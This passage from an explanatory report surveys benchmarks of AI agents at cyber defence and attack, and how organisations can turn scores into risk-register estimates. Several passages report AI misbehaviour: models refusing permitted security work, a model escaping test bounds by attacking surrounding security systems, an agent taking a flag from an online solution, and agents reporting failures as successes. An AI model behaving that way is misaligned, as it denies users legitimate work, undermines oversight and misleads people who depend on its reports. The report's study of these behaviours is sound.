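If so, both figures are useful. Coverage is closer to the chance that a SOC would notice each part of an attack, and the share of events is closer to how much of the attack it could reconstruct. The 46% is Opus's average coverage, not the share of the evidence it found. The pass mark of 50% applies to each tactic separately, and Opus fell short on 8 of the 13. MSSP Alert's *AI Models Can Attack, But Can They Defend?* compares the 46% average with that mark, which makes Opus look as if it narrowly failed.

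### Investigations with questions and hints

*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested agents on Boss of the SOC, a public competition from Splunk, which makes software for searching logs. In the competition's first edition, from 2017, attackers deface a fictional company's website, and in a separate incident, ransomware (software that locks files and demands payment) infects the company's computers.

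The agent answers 31 questions worth 10,300 points in total. It can search the logs, look up who owns an internet address and make a few web searches. After a wrong answer it receives a hint, but a correct answer after a hint earns fewer points. For 23 of the questions, it receives the official answers to the earlier questions they depend on, so an agent that misunderstood the start of the attack can still do well on later questions.

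Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9% of the points in Boss of the SOC, averaged over three runs of each question. GPT-5.6 Terra earned 92.1% and GPT-5.5 earned 81.0%. These scores are far higher than any in the Cyber Defense Benchmark, but the two tests differ in their models, logs, scoring and the help they give agents. One correct fact earns full marks on a Boss of the SOC question, while the Cyber Defense Benchmark requires agents to list every malicious event. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the 90-point difference comes from better models.

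Some of the models also seem to have learned the answers in training. Solutions to a competition this old are easy to find online. Kassianik and colleagues blocked the agents from finding them during the test, but couldn't remove them from the models' training data. To check whether models could answer from training alone, they reran six of them without tools or access to the logs.

| Model | No tools, question only | No tools, given earlier answers | With logs and tools |
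|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.0% | 74.8% | 93.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18.4% | 39.3% | 92.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.5% | 77.2% | 91.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 14.6% | 19.9% | 88.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.1% | 18.9% | 83.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.9% | 62.1% | 81.0% |

Opus 4.8 earned half the points without seeing any evidence. The most likely reason is that it had memorized answers, though a model can also guess some from the wording of a question or from the answers to earlier questions. Kassianik and colleagues consider the pattern consistent with contamination but can't prove how it arose.

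The best evidence that agents can investigate comes from lower-ranked models. Claude Fable 5 scored 14.6% from the questions alone and 88.4% with the logs, so it must have found most of its answers in the data. The same is true of Terra and Luna. Agents were therefore already good at guided investigation by July, even if the scores are too high.

More searching did not produce better answers. Opus 4.8 used about 6 tool calls per question, while DeepSeek v4 Flash used about 48 and scored 73.0%. Doubling DeepSeek's spending limit raised its score by less than one point. Kassianik and colleagues conclude that choosing the right searches matters more than a large budget in this kind of work. Most of their results fit that conclusion, but GPT-5.5 gained 7 points when it could spend more than $0.80 per question.

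The test has only 31 questions about two incidents, and Kassianik and colleagues don't claim it measures whether agents are ready for a real security operations center.

### Hacking puzzles and refusals

Kassianik and colleagues also ran the agents on Cybench, a set of 39 hacking puzzles in which the agent has to break into a small practice system or crack a code to find hidden text. GPT-5.5 solved 94.1% of them, averaged over three attempts at each, at a cost of $1.16 per solved puzzle, while Claude Fable 5 scored zero.

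Fable 5 scored zero because it refused all 117 attempts before making any tool calls. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 attempts and scored 9.4%, then scored 87.2% after the researchers' account passed an OpenAI verification check in July. Something else may also have changed between the runs, because Sol's score on the Splunk investigations fell from 91.4% to 78.8% over the same period, and verification alone would not obviously make a model worse at defence.

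Refusals were much rarer in the investigations, affecting 5 of Fable 5's 93 attempts, and the model still earned 88.4% of the points. Defenders should test for refusals anyway, because evidence of an attack often contains the malicious code and commands that safety filters screen for.

Simbian's Kumar told MSSP Alert that models that excel at offence "fail miserably at defense", because an attacker has a clear target while a defender has only partial traces. This is a good explanation of why hunting is hard, but percentages from tests of different difficulty can't show that defence is harder in general. Opus 4.8 did better on the Splunk investigations than on the puzzles (93.9% against 76.2%), and GPT-5.5 did worse (81.0% against 94.1%). Agents seem to do well at both attack and defence when the task has a definite answer, as the puzzles and the Splunk questions do.

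### Cleaning up after an attack

After an attack is found, someone has to remove everything the attacker left behind. *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this work on 10 cloud computers. The researchers attacked the computers themselves, choosing attacks that resembled those on 372 real compromised machines. The lead researchers work at Alibaba, which also makes the Qwen models in the test.

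The agent gets a copy of the computer's disk, along with the alerts and scan results from a security product. Only 30 to 40% of the attacker's actions triggered an alert, so the agent has to find the rest on the disk. It then writes reports on the attack and a plan for repairing the damage, but does not carry it out. Three language models grade the reports against 280 checkpoints, with separate marks for detection and planning.

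None of the 23 models earned full marks on any incident. An incident has about 28 checkpoints, and a single incomplete repair prevents full marks, so the average scores are more informative.

| Model | Detection | Repair plan | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (nine incidents) | 79.0% | 65.7% | 13.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 58.0% | 20.2 |
| GLM-5.1 | 76.3% | 59.2% | 17.1 |
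| GPT-5.5 | 70.7% | 36.0% | 34.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.8% | 31.5% | 23.3 |

Every model was better at finding problems than at planning repairs. In an incident based on Log4j, a notorious flaw in widely used software, GPT-5.5 scored 96.5% for detection and 33.3% for its repair plan. Agents usually began with a correct step, such as stopping a malicious program or deleting a file. But they left out later steps, such as replacing stolen passwords, blocking the attacker's connection or checking that the company's service still worked.

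The agents were also weaker at finding persistence mechanisms, which let an attacker return after a restart or a clean-up. They scored 58.8% on these on average, compared with 75.4% for detecting malicious files, programs and connections. In one incident, the attacker guesses a password, installs software that mines cryptocurrency and sets up scheduled tasks. A responder who deletes the mining software but overlooks a scheduled task may find the miner running again the next day.

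Even so, the agents did far better than a conventional scan of the same disks. The scan scored 43.6% for malicious files, programs and connections and only 2.1% for persistence mechanisms. A company could benefit from an agent's findings even if it would be unwise to let the agent declare the incident closed.

Opus 4.7's first place depends on how refusals are counted. It refused every attempt at an incident involving a worm, a program that spreads itself between computers, so Wang and colleagues averaged its scores over the other nine incidents. Counting the refused incident as zero would have lowered its scores to 71.1% and 59.1% and given Opus 4.6 the best average. The scores also call for caution because all three judges are language models, and two of them, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, are in the table above.

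### Simbian's 95% and the autonomous SOC

Simbian attributes the low scores on its benchmark partly to the simple loop in which it ran the models. It argues that the models need a better harness that supplies facts about a company's computers and users and guides the investigation. In the announcement, Kumar says Simbian has achieved "95% accuracy in production enterprise environments" by using some of these techniques.

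The announcement doesn't define accuracy or give the number of cases, and a program can have high accuracy while missing every attack if few alerts are real. Suppose a SOC receives 1,000 alerts, of which 50 are real attacks. A program that dismisses every alert is right 950 times, so its accuracy is 95% and its recall is zero. Simbian's product is surely better than that, but the claim as worded doesn't rule out such a result.

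Hunting is also hard to measure in production because nobody has a complete list of the attacks on a real company. Attacks that both the agent and the staff missed are left out of the calculation. To measure hunting, a company can stage attacks and count how many the agent finds. Without such a test, the 95% figure more likely describes how often staff agreed with the agent's decisions about alerts, and judging alerts is a different task from the hunting tested in the benchmark.

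The 95% and the 3.8% are therefore not a before-and-after comparison. Simbian could make one by running its product on the Cyber Defense Benchmark, but the announcement includes no such score. Simbian also sells a harness, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion that models fail without one.

A harness may still help. *Benchmarking LLM-Assisted Blue Teaming via Standardized Threat Hunting* (2025) divides defensive work into 30 tasks, leads models through them in a set order, and reports better results than with open-ended reasoning. This supports Simbian's claim that a harness helps, but not the size of the improvement Simbian claims. Jacobs writes that Simbian's findings suggest the platform matters more than the model, but Simbian's benchmark can't show that because every model ran in the same simple loop.

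Simbian markets its product as an "autonomous system" for security operations with "human-level reasoning". Its own researchers require at least 50% recall on every tactic for unsupervised use, and the company has not shown that its product meets this minimum. SecurityBrief reports that many security tools have come with similar promises of autonomous alert sorting, hunting or incident analysis, while consistent standards for checking those promises are still emerging.

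"Autonomous SOC" could describe a product that does any or all of the four tasks in the first table. A vendor's claim that its agent closes routine alerts on its own may be true, but the buyer needs to know whether the claim extends to hunting. Black Hat MEA recommends asking how the vendor scores the product, whether it can run on the buyer's own logs, and what makes it continue investigating when the model would otherwise stop.

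### Models released since August 2026

Simbian's April results predate all the models that now lead the general rankings, and tests of newer models mostly measure other defensive skills. Vals AI's *CyberBench v1.1* (2026), for example, covers finding and fixing software bugs. A model called Wonder led that benchmark on November 5 with 80.4%, while GPT-6 Sol scored 78.0% and Gemini 4 Argon 77.9%. An agent that can find a flaw in code may still be unable to tell from a log that someone has exploited it.

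Two broader tests of defensive work appeared in the autumn. *Artificial Analysis Cyber Index tests defensive AI security models* (Daws, 2026) covered the first in September. GreyNoise, which records attacks on internet-connected systems, released the second on November 12. GreyNoise tests 46 models on 145 problems and reports refusals, time and cost as well as performance. In two of the test's three parts, the model writes rules to detect malicious network traffic or files. The third part, attack forensics, is the closest to hunting. GreyNoise checks all answers against its own labelled recordings.

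Consistency across runs matters as much as the average score, because an agent can miss an attack in one bad run. *Choose your fighter* (Bianco, 2026) tested 66 combinations of model and reasoning effort at Cisco Talos, a security research group. The agents examined 80,054 log records and judged how likely the data was to be artificial. Higher effort often cost more without improving the result, and some combinations that typically scored well still had an occasional weak run.

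Bianco chose the task because it uses many of the same skills as investigating an incident, but it is only a rough substitute. The data was always artificial, so an agent that was suspicious of everything would have scored well, even though it would overwhelm the staff of a security operations center (SOC) with false alarms.

Agents have probably become better at hunting for attacks since April, but they may still not be good at it. The best score on AutomationBench rose almost sixfold between April and November. If hunting had improved by the same factor, the best agent would now flag about a fifth of malicious events. That is a guess, since AutomationBench tests a different kind of work, and the true figure could be much higher or lower. A company that needs a current figure can request the Cyber Defense Benchmark from Chona and colleagues and run a newer model on it.

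## How well agents carry out attacks

Outside tests have supported much of what the AI laboratories claimed about agents' ability to carry out attacks, whereas claims about office work and threat hunting have often exceeded the test results. Some attack results have also exceeded the testers' own expectations. On December 1, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into a hardened practice network in all 12 of its attempts. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) quotes AISI's chief executive, who had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer".

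### Four settings for an attack

A success means something different in each of the settings where agents attack computers.

| Setting | What the agent faces | What a success shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking puzzle | A small practice system with a hidden piece of text, called a flag | The agent can exploit one kind of weakness | Whether it can combine many steps |
| Cyber range | A simulated network that takes many steps to attack | The agent can plan and sustain a whole attack | Whether defenders would stop it |
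| Real software | A current product in which nobody has planted a flaw | The agent can find weaknesses that people missed | Whether it could use them against a particular company |
| Defended organisation | A live network whose staff watch for attacks and respond | The attack works in practice | How often similar attacks fail |

Most of the published scores come from puzzles, ranges and real software. The evidence about live organisations consists mainly of incident reports.

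### Hacking puzzles

No model could solve AISI's expert-level puzzles before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to selected organisations, solved them 73% of the time. AISI cautions that even these puzzles test skills in isolation, whereas a real attack can take human experts days or weeks.

RAND, a US research organisation, compared agents with people on the same puzzles. In its first study, novices and technically trained people had eight hours and help from chatbots from August 2025. They almost never solved the harder puzzles, and the chatbots made no statistically significant difference. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues then gave the puzzles to Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6 (*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, 2026). It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total.

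The models in the retest were newer than those in the earlier study, and they worked as agents instead of giving advice. The comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed. The researchers used simple prompts with no real security knowledge in them and stepped in only when a program hung. This suggests that a novice could do the same, although the retest didn't test novices. In one case, a model saved time by using the progress another model had left on the target.

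A correct flag does not prove that the agent attacked anything. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,435 attempts by six models at 240 puzzles. The agents produced a correct flag in 1,056 attempts. Two language models read the record of each run to determine where the flag first appeared and whether the agent had attacked the target before then. Security researchers rechecked a sample of 92 runs and mostly agreed with the two models' judgments.

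| How the agent obtained the flag | Share of flags |
|---|---|
| It carried out an attack | 72.9% |
| It worked out the answer by reasoning, with no attack in the record | 10.9% |
| Neither | 16.2% |

In most of the unsupported cases, the flag was exposed in the puzzle where the agent could read it. Only 17 cases involved memory or an outside source. In one of these, Claude Opus 4.8 could not connect to the target, so it found the organisers' published solution online and took the flag from there.

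Counting only flags that followed an attack lowered the models' scores by 17 to 23 points. Across all models, about three-quarters of attempts produced a flag, but only a little over half included a demonstrated attack. The stricter count wrongly excludes some legitimate solutions, because some puzzles can be solved by working out a code through reasoning. It also changed the ranking of the models, so a small lead on a puzzle leaderboard is weak evidence that a model is better at carrying out attacks.

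The share of unsupported flags ranged from 8.6% on one set of puzzles to 31.0% on Cybench. GPT-5.5 scored 94.1% on Cybench in the study by Kassianik and colleagues, but that score is best read as an upper limit on demonstrated attacks. Subtracting 31% would not correct the score, because the share of unsupported flags would change with a different harness or tighter limits on internet access.

Some agents look for shortcuts outside the task. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI describes giving models extremely hard hacking tasks to see whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its safeguards off, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

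### AISI's cyber ranges

*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports AISI's tests of seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. The models attacked two ranges, a company network that takes 32 steps to compromise and an industrial control system that takes seven. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 14 hours for the company network.

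Newer models got further on the same budget of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. With 10 million tokens, AISI found that GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. The best single run reached step 22, but this covered only about 6 of the 14 hours of expert work because the later steps take an expert longer. On the industrial system, the newest models averaged 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps.

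Agents also completed more steps with larger token budgets. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens increased the number of completed steps by up to 59%. Each tenfold increase in budget added a similar number of steps, and AISI found no point at which the gains stopped. An attacker needs no technical skill to raise the budget. Reports of range scores should therefore state the budget used, and a low score on a small budget may be a poor guide to what a better-funded attacker could do.

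These results soon went out of date. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the whole attack on the company network in 6 of 10 attempts and the attack on the industrial system in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed the company network attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

AISI also tracks the length of hacking tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. In February 2026 it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its earlier estimate of eight months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend. AISI had limited the models to 2.5 million tokens per task to keep the results comparable, so the test understated what they could do. Without the limit, they succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a length.

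Both of those ranges simulate small, undefended networks that the attacker has already entered. AISI therefore spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the range has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in.

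| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | — | — |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

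AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) stresses that the models ran with their safeguards off, so the results don't show what a member of the public could get them to do. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists further caveats. A misconfigured router gave the models an easier start than AISI intended. AISI had switched off some of Windows' built-in protections because they did not work well in the simulation. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users. Its computers had automated protection, but there was no security operations center and nobody to respond to an attack.

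The absence of defenders probably matters most. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run lasted 15 hours, and on a monitored network any failed experiment could have alerted someone. Some of the other differences could make real companies easier to attack, since they have old software and staff who can be deceived. AISI expects that a larger budget, a better harness or a human guide could improve the results.

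### The claims about Claude Mythos and GPT-6 Astra

Anthropic announced in April that Mythos Preview "demonstrates a leap" in finding and exploiting software flaws. It considered the model so dangerous that it launched Project Glasswing, a programme worth over $100 million to help selected organisations secure their software first. Sceptics accused the company of exaggerating, pointing out that GPT-5.5 scored about as well on several tests and was released without catastrophe.

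Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examines the public evidence for each half of the claim. For exploiting known flaws, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the existing trend (margin of error 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Some sceptics had relied on tests of an early version of Mythos, which was close to GPT-5.5. Other tests were too easy to separate the two models. Epoch AI calls Mythos much better than GPT-5.5, but the margins of error overlap, so the size of the lead is uncertain.

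Anthropic's claim holds up well for exploiting flaws, but the sceptics have a stronger case on finding them. Serious flaws recorded by 21 major organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing also paid for a lot of searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. The maintainers of curl, which is heavily audited, had already used several AI tools on it. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools.

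OpenAI made a more specific claim about GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI at first said only that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability, the level at which its policy requires stronger safeguards. In September it concluded that Astra had reached that level. A model qualifies if it meets either of these conditions:

- It can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human help.
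- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

Astra scored 100% on a public test of exploiting known flaws. OpenAI thought the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 recent flaws. Astra also did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on that test. In assessments led by experts, Astra found and exploited previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

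Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, worked with OpenAI to try Astra on 226 challenges involving current software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of them (38%), compared with 34 (15%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra solved none in the hardest category, and Irregular found no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". The difficulty labels are only predictions, and Astra did better on "Hard" challenges (39%) than on "Medium" ones (30%).

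These results leave some doubt about the condition that covers "many" hardened systems. Zero Energy is better evidence for the other condition, because Astra received one objective and had to devise the attack itself. According to Constantin, AISI thinks its results support OpenAI's rating.

OpenAI also had a reason not to invent the "Critical" rating, since the company delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. However, the rating does advertise the model's power. Ordinary customers get less capability than these scores suggest, because the standard product refuses many hacking requests and OpenAI limits access to the most advanced abilities.

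### Finding flaws and fixing them

Finding a flaw makes software safer only after someone fixes it and users install the fix. GPT-6 Astra found previously unknown flaws, which Irregular is reporting to the affected parties. Irregular withheld the technical details because some of the flaws may still be present in software that people use.

After an agent reports a flaw, a maintainer still has to confirm it, judge its severity, and write and test a repair. Mythos Preview may reduce the work of confirming flaws, since a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. Until the flaws are fixed, the number found measures the agent's skill but is a poor measure of anyone's security.

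In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) quotes the head of the NCSC as saying that the Linux kernel project alone had fixed over a thousand flaws in a month. As of early November, experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploit flaws.

### Attacks on real organisations

Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, adds that the attacks involved no new weaknesses and that the agents' tools gave attackers no new abilities. The agents mainly made familiar attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

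Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta accidentally broke into real systems during security tests in the summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords.

These incidents show that agents can get into some live organisations. They don't provide a success rate, because nobody has a full count of failed attempts. They also don't show that an agent could do to a well-defended company what Astra did to Zero Energy. The NCSC nevertheless wrote in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that the progress of the leading models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

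### Why attack may score higher than defence

David Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, argues that AI is better suited to attack than to defense because an attacker gets a clear signal of whether a break-in worked. Defensive work often has no such signal. A mistake can also shut down the system being protected, so a person has to weigh each defensive action.

The way tests count success widens the difference. Suppose a network has 20 weak points, and an equally skilled attacker and defender each have a 10% chance of spotting any given one, independently of the others. The attacker succeeds by finding at least one, which has an 88% chance of happening (1 − 0.9²⁰). The defender needs to find all 20 but finds two on average, for a score of 10%. A threat hunter who has to find every trace of an attack is in the defender's position.

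Several results fit this explanation. Claude Opus 4.6 solved every RAND puzzle but flagged only 3.8% of malicious events in the Cyber Defense Benchmark. Agents kept making progress with extra budget in AISI's ranges, where they can see that an attempt has failed and try another, but some agents in the hunting test gave up before using all their queries.

However, a clear goal seems to matter more than whether the agent is attacking or defending, as Claude Opus 4.8's high score on the Splunk investigations suggests. Defenders also search their own software for flaws, which gives the same clear feedback as attack. According to Epoch AI, Palo Alto Networks, a security company in Project Glasswing, claimed that AI models had done a year's worth of such testing in under three weeks, but gave no success rate. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, which draws on joint work with the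 NCSC, lists strengthening systems in this way among the main uses of AI for defenders.

An attacker needs only one route, but that route may have many steps. In AISI's study, Opus 4.6 never got beyond step 22 of 32, even though nobody was trying to stop it.

An attacker's failed attempts give feedback to active defenders as well as to the attacker. Irregular's results suggest that agents are weaker against such defenders. GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in almost every category, but it scored 52% on evasion, which generally means avoiding detection, compared with Sol's 51%. Sperisen and colleagues recommend tests in which skilled defenders can detect and counter the attack. Such tests cost more, and their results depend on the defenders' skill, but they would score attack and defence on the same network and by the same outcome.

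## How to use benchmark scores in a risk register

A benchmark score can help an organisation estimate the likelihood in a risk register entry. Most of the rest of the entry depends on the organisation, including what the agent can change there, how much harm a mistake would do and who checks the work.

### The fields of an entry

NIST recently updated three publications in its IR 8286 series on connecting cybersecurity with an organisation's wider risk management. The main one, by Quinn and colleagues, has a template with a dozen fields. The version below keeps the most important fields, separates the scenario from its cause, and adds a review trigger. The original template leaves the date of the next assessment to a separate, more detailed record.

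| Field | What it contains | What a benchmark can add |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | What could go wrong and what harm would follow | Examples of realistic failures |
| Cause | The weakness that lets it happen | Common reasons for failure |
| Likelihood | How often it is likely to happen in a stated period | A starting estimate |
| Impact | The loss if it happens, including knock-on losses | Very little |
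| Controls | Measures that prevent the problem or limit the damage | Results for controls that someone has tested |
| Residual risk | The likelihood and impact that remain with the controls in place | Very little until the organisation tests its own controls |
| Owner | The person accountable for the risk | Nothing |
| Review trigger | The date or event that requires a new assessment | New results that bear on the entry |

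The scenario has to be specific. Quinn and colleagues give "I'm worried about floods" as an example of a risk that nobody can analyse, and "our AI agent may be unreliable" has the same problem. A usable version would be "If two customers have similar names, the agent could mark the wrong deal as won, and finance would then report revenue that does not exist."

Impact depends more on what an agent is allowed to do than on how advanced it is. A simple program that can make payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. The entry should also include secondary losses, such as customers who leave after a billing error.

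The owner must be a person in the organisation, even if a vendor built and runs the agent. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong information its website chatbot gave a customer about bereavement fares.

ISO 31000, the international risk management standard, describes a similar process of identifying, analysing, treating and reviewing risks, but it has no template for a register. It uses "level of risk" for the combination of likelihood and impact, which Quinn and colleagues call "exposure". An organisation can use one register to follow both documents.

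### What supervisors and the law require

NIST's guidance is voluntary for private companies, and the template has no special fields for AI agents. Banks face closer questioning, but US supervisors have mostly avoided firm rules.

In April 2026 the three main federal banking agencies replaced their guidance on managing the risks of statistical models. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", although banks are still expected to choose suitable controls for them. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced plans to ask for information on banks' use of AI. Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) reports that in May the OCC thought banks might use agents more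 for important financial decisions, but warned that methods of validating such systems were still developing. The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026) reports that in June regulators were questioning banks about their use of AI but not yet telling them what to do.

More detailed guidance followed in the autumn. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) describes a set of questions, documents and risk tiers for the state agencies that supervise about 79% of US banks. On November 4 the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its own examiners. The OCC now uses "super intelligence" for what it used to call artificial intelligence, so the framework covers ordinary AI.

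In its supervisory framework, the OCC (2026) tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, so an agent's mistakes belong under existing headings, such as operational or credit risk. The OCC also suggests stronger controls where a failure would do more harm. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) stresses that the framework creates no enforceable requirements. The framework still shows a bank what examiners may ask.

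The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank, issued AI risk-management guidelines for all financial institutions in October. They take effect on October 7, 2027 (Xinhua, *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions*, 2026). Institutions must assess AI risks throughout a system's life, in proportion to the risk. They are also accountable for AI that other companies develop or operate for them (CNA, *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines*, 2026). MAS plans to consult in 2027 on extra guidance for AI agents (Tan, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*, 2026).

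The EU AI Act has no separate category for agents and regulates mainly by use. An agent that screens job applicants or assesses people's creditworthiness generally counts as high-risk, while one that schedules fire drills does not. Providers of a high-risk system must manage its risks throughout its life and design it so that people can oversee it. Companies that use the system must assign competent people to oversee it. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, so a company should check the date for its system.

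### From a score to a likelihood

A failure rate from a benchmark is a good estimate of an organisation's own failure rate only if four conditions hold:

- The benchmark's tasks are similar to the organisation's work, in difficulty as well as subject.
- The organisation uses the same model, harness and settings.
- Someone has measured how often that agent reports its failures as successes.
- The result is recent enough to describe the version in use.

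A company about to buy a sales agent built on Gemini 4 Neon might enter a failure rate of 41% in its risk register, because Zapier lists Neon at 58.97% on AutomationBench's sales tasks.

The score is recent, but the other conditions are doubtful. Zapier made the tasks unusually hard, and the vendor probably uses a different harness. Neon got its score at an extra-high reasoning setting, which the vendor may have lowered to save money. Zapier's figures for false reports of completion cover only three models from April. The company could reasonably rate the likelihood of failure on complex sales tasks as "high" for now, but it has no good basis for entering 41%.

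The company's real failure rate could be higher or lower, because the benchmark's flaws don't all point the same way.

A failure rate per task is different from the likelihood of a scenario. An agent that fails 3% of its tasks is almost certain to make some mistake in a month of 1,000 workflows. It is more useful to estimate how many mistakes will go unnoticed and how likely one of them is to be serious.

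### Estimating undetected errors

An agent's failure is easier to handle if the agent reports it. The more dangerous failures are those that the agent reports as successes and a reviewer then misses. Their expected number is:

undetected errors = workflows × failure rate × share of failures reported as done × share missed by review

If an agent failed 45% of 1,000 hard workflows and reported 87% of those failures as done, about 392 errors (1,000 × 0.45 × 0.87) would go undetected without review. A review that catches 90% of them would leave about 39.

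The 45% is close to the failure rate of the best agents on AutomationBench in November. The 87% comes from a different test, the browser test by Artificial Analysis, which pooled several models and counted attempts with only small mistakes. The 90% is an assumption. The result therefore only illustrates how the numbers combine, and the organisation should replace each input with its own measurement.

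The table shows how the result changes when one input changes.

| Inputs for 1,000 workflows | Undetected without review | Undetected if review catches 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 45% fail, 87% of failures reported as done | 392 | 39 |
| 32% fail, as in AutomationBench's best areas | 278 | 28 |
| 57% fail, as in its weakest area | 496 | 50 |
| 72% of failures reported as done, as with Claude Opus 4.7 in April | 324 | 32 |
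| 13% of failures reported as done, as with GPT-5.2 in customer service | 59 | 6 |
| Simple workflows, of which 3% fail | 26 | 3 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 failed 3% of AutomationBench's simple tasks. The result differs by a factor of 15 between the two types of work, much more than between AutomationBench's best and weakest areas. A company that uses one agent for both types should give each its own entry in the risk register.

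Review quality matters just as much. If reviewers catch 80% of the 392 errors instead of 90%, the number they miss doubles to 78. A weak automated checker might barely help. One like StateAct's would leave about 350 errors.

Multiplying the shares also assumes that they apply to the same kinds of error. A reviewer might catch 90% of mistakes in general but only 70% of those the agent has described in a confident report, which would leave 117 errors.

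The company can then estimate the likelihood of a serious loss. Suppose it runs 1,000 hard workflows every month and 1 in 500 undetected errors is serious. With 39 undetected errors a month, the chance of at least one serious error in a year is about 61%. For simple workflows reviewed the same way, the chance is about 6%. Quinn and colleagues recommend using the same time frame for every entry, so that the register does not mix a monthly error rate with an annual chance of a data breach.

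### Why a local trial is better evidence

A trial on the organisation's own workflows can meet all four conditions at once. The Federal Reserve recommends comparing a model's output with real-world outcomes, and checking vendors' models as well as those built in-house. Its guidance excludes agents, but both principles are useful for them. A trial could go as follows:

1. Take a random sample of past requests for which staff know the correct result. Hard and easy requests should appear as often as they do at work.
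2. Copy the relevant records into a test environment, so that a mistake can't reach a customer.
3. Run the exact product the organisation plans to use, with the same permissions and settings. Repeat some requests to see whether the results vary.
4. Compare the final records with the correct result, without looking at the agent's report.
5. Read the report and record whether it admitted any failure.
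6. Give the completed work to the usual reviewers, and count how many of the known errors they catch.

The trial measures the failure rate, the share of false reports and the quality of the review on the same tasks. It can also show whether the agent fails on rare but expensive requests, which an average would hide.

A small trial leaves much uncertainty about the true failure rate. If 6 of 200 workflows fail, the measured rate is 3%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.4% to 6.4%. Even if none of 100 workflows fail, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 3%. The organisation should record the range as well as the measured rate.

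A benchmark score is still useful before the trial and can be combined with the trial's results afterward. Bayesian analysis, one of the methods Quinn and colleagues list, starts with an estimate and updates it as evidence arrives. Suppose a company starts with the benchmark's 45% failure rate but gives it only as much weight as 10 local workflows, because the benchmark's tasks are so different from its own. It then runs 100 of its own workflows, and 12 fail. The updated estimate is (4.5 + 12) ÷ (10 + 100), or 15%, which is close to the local rate of 12% because the local results have ten times the weight.

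### Four sample entries

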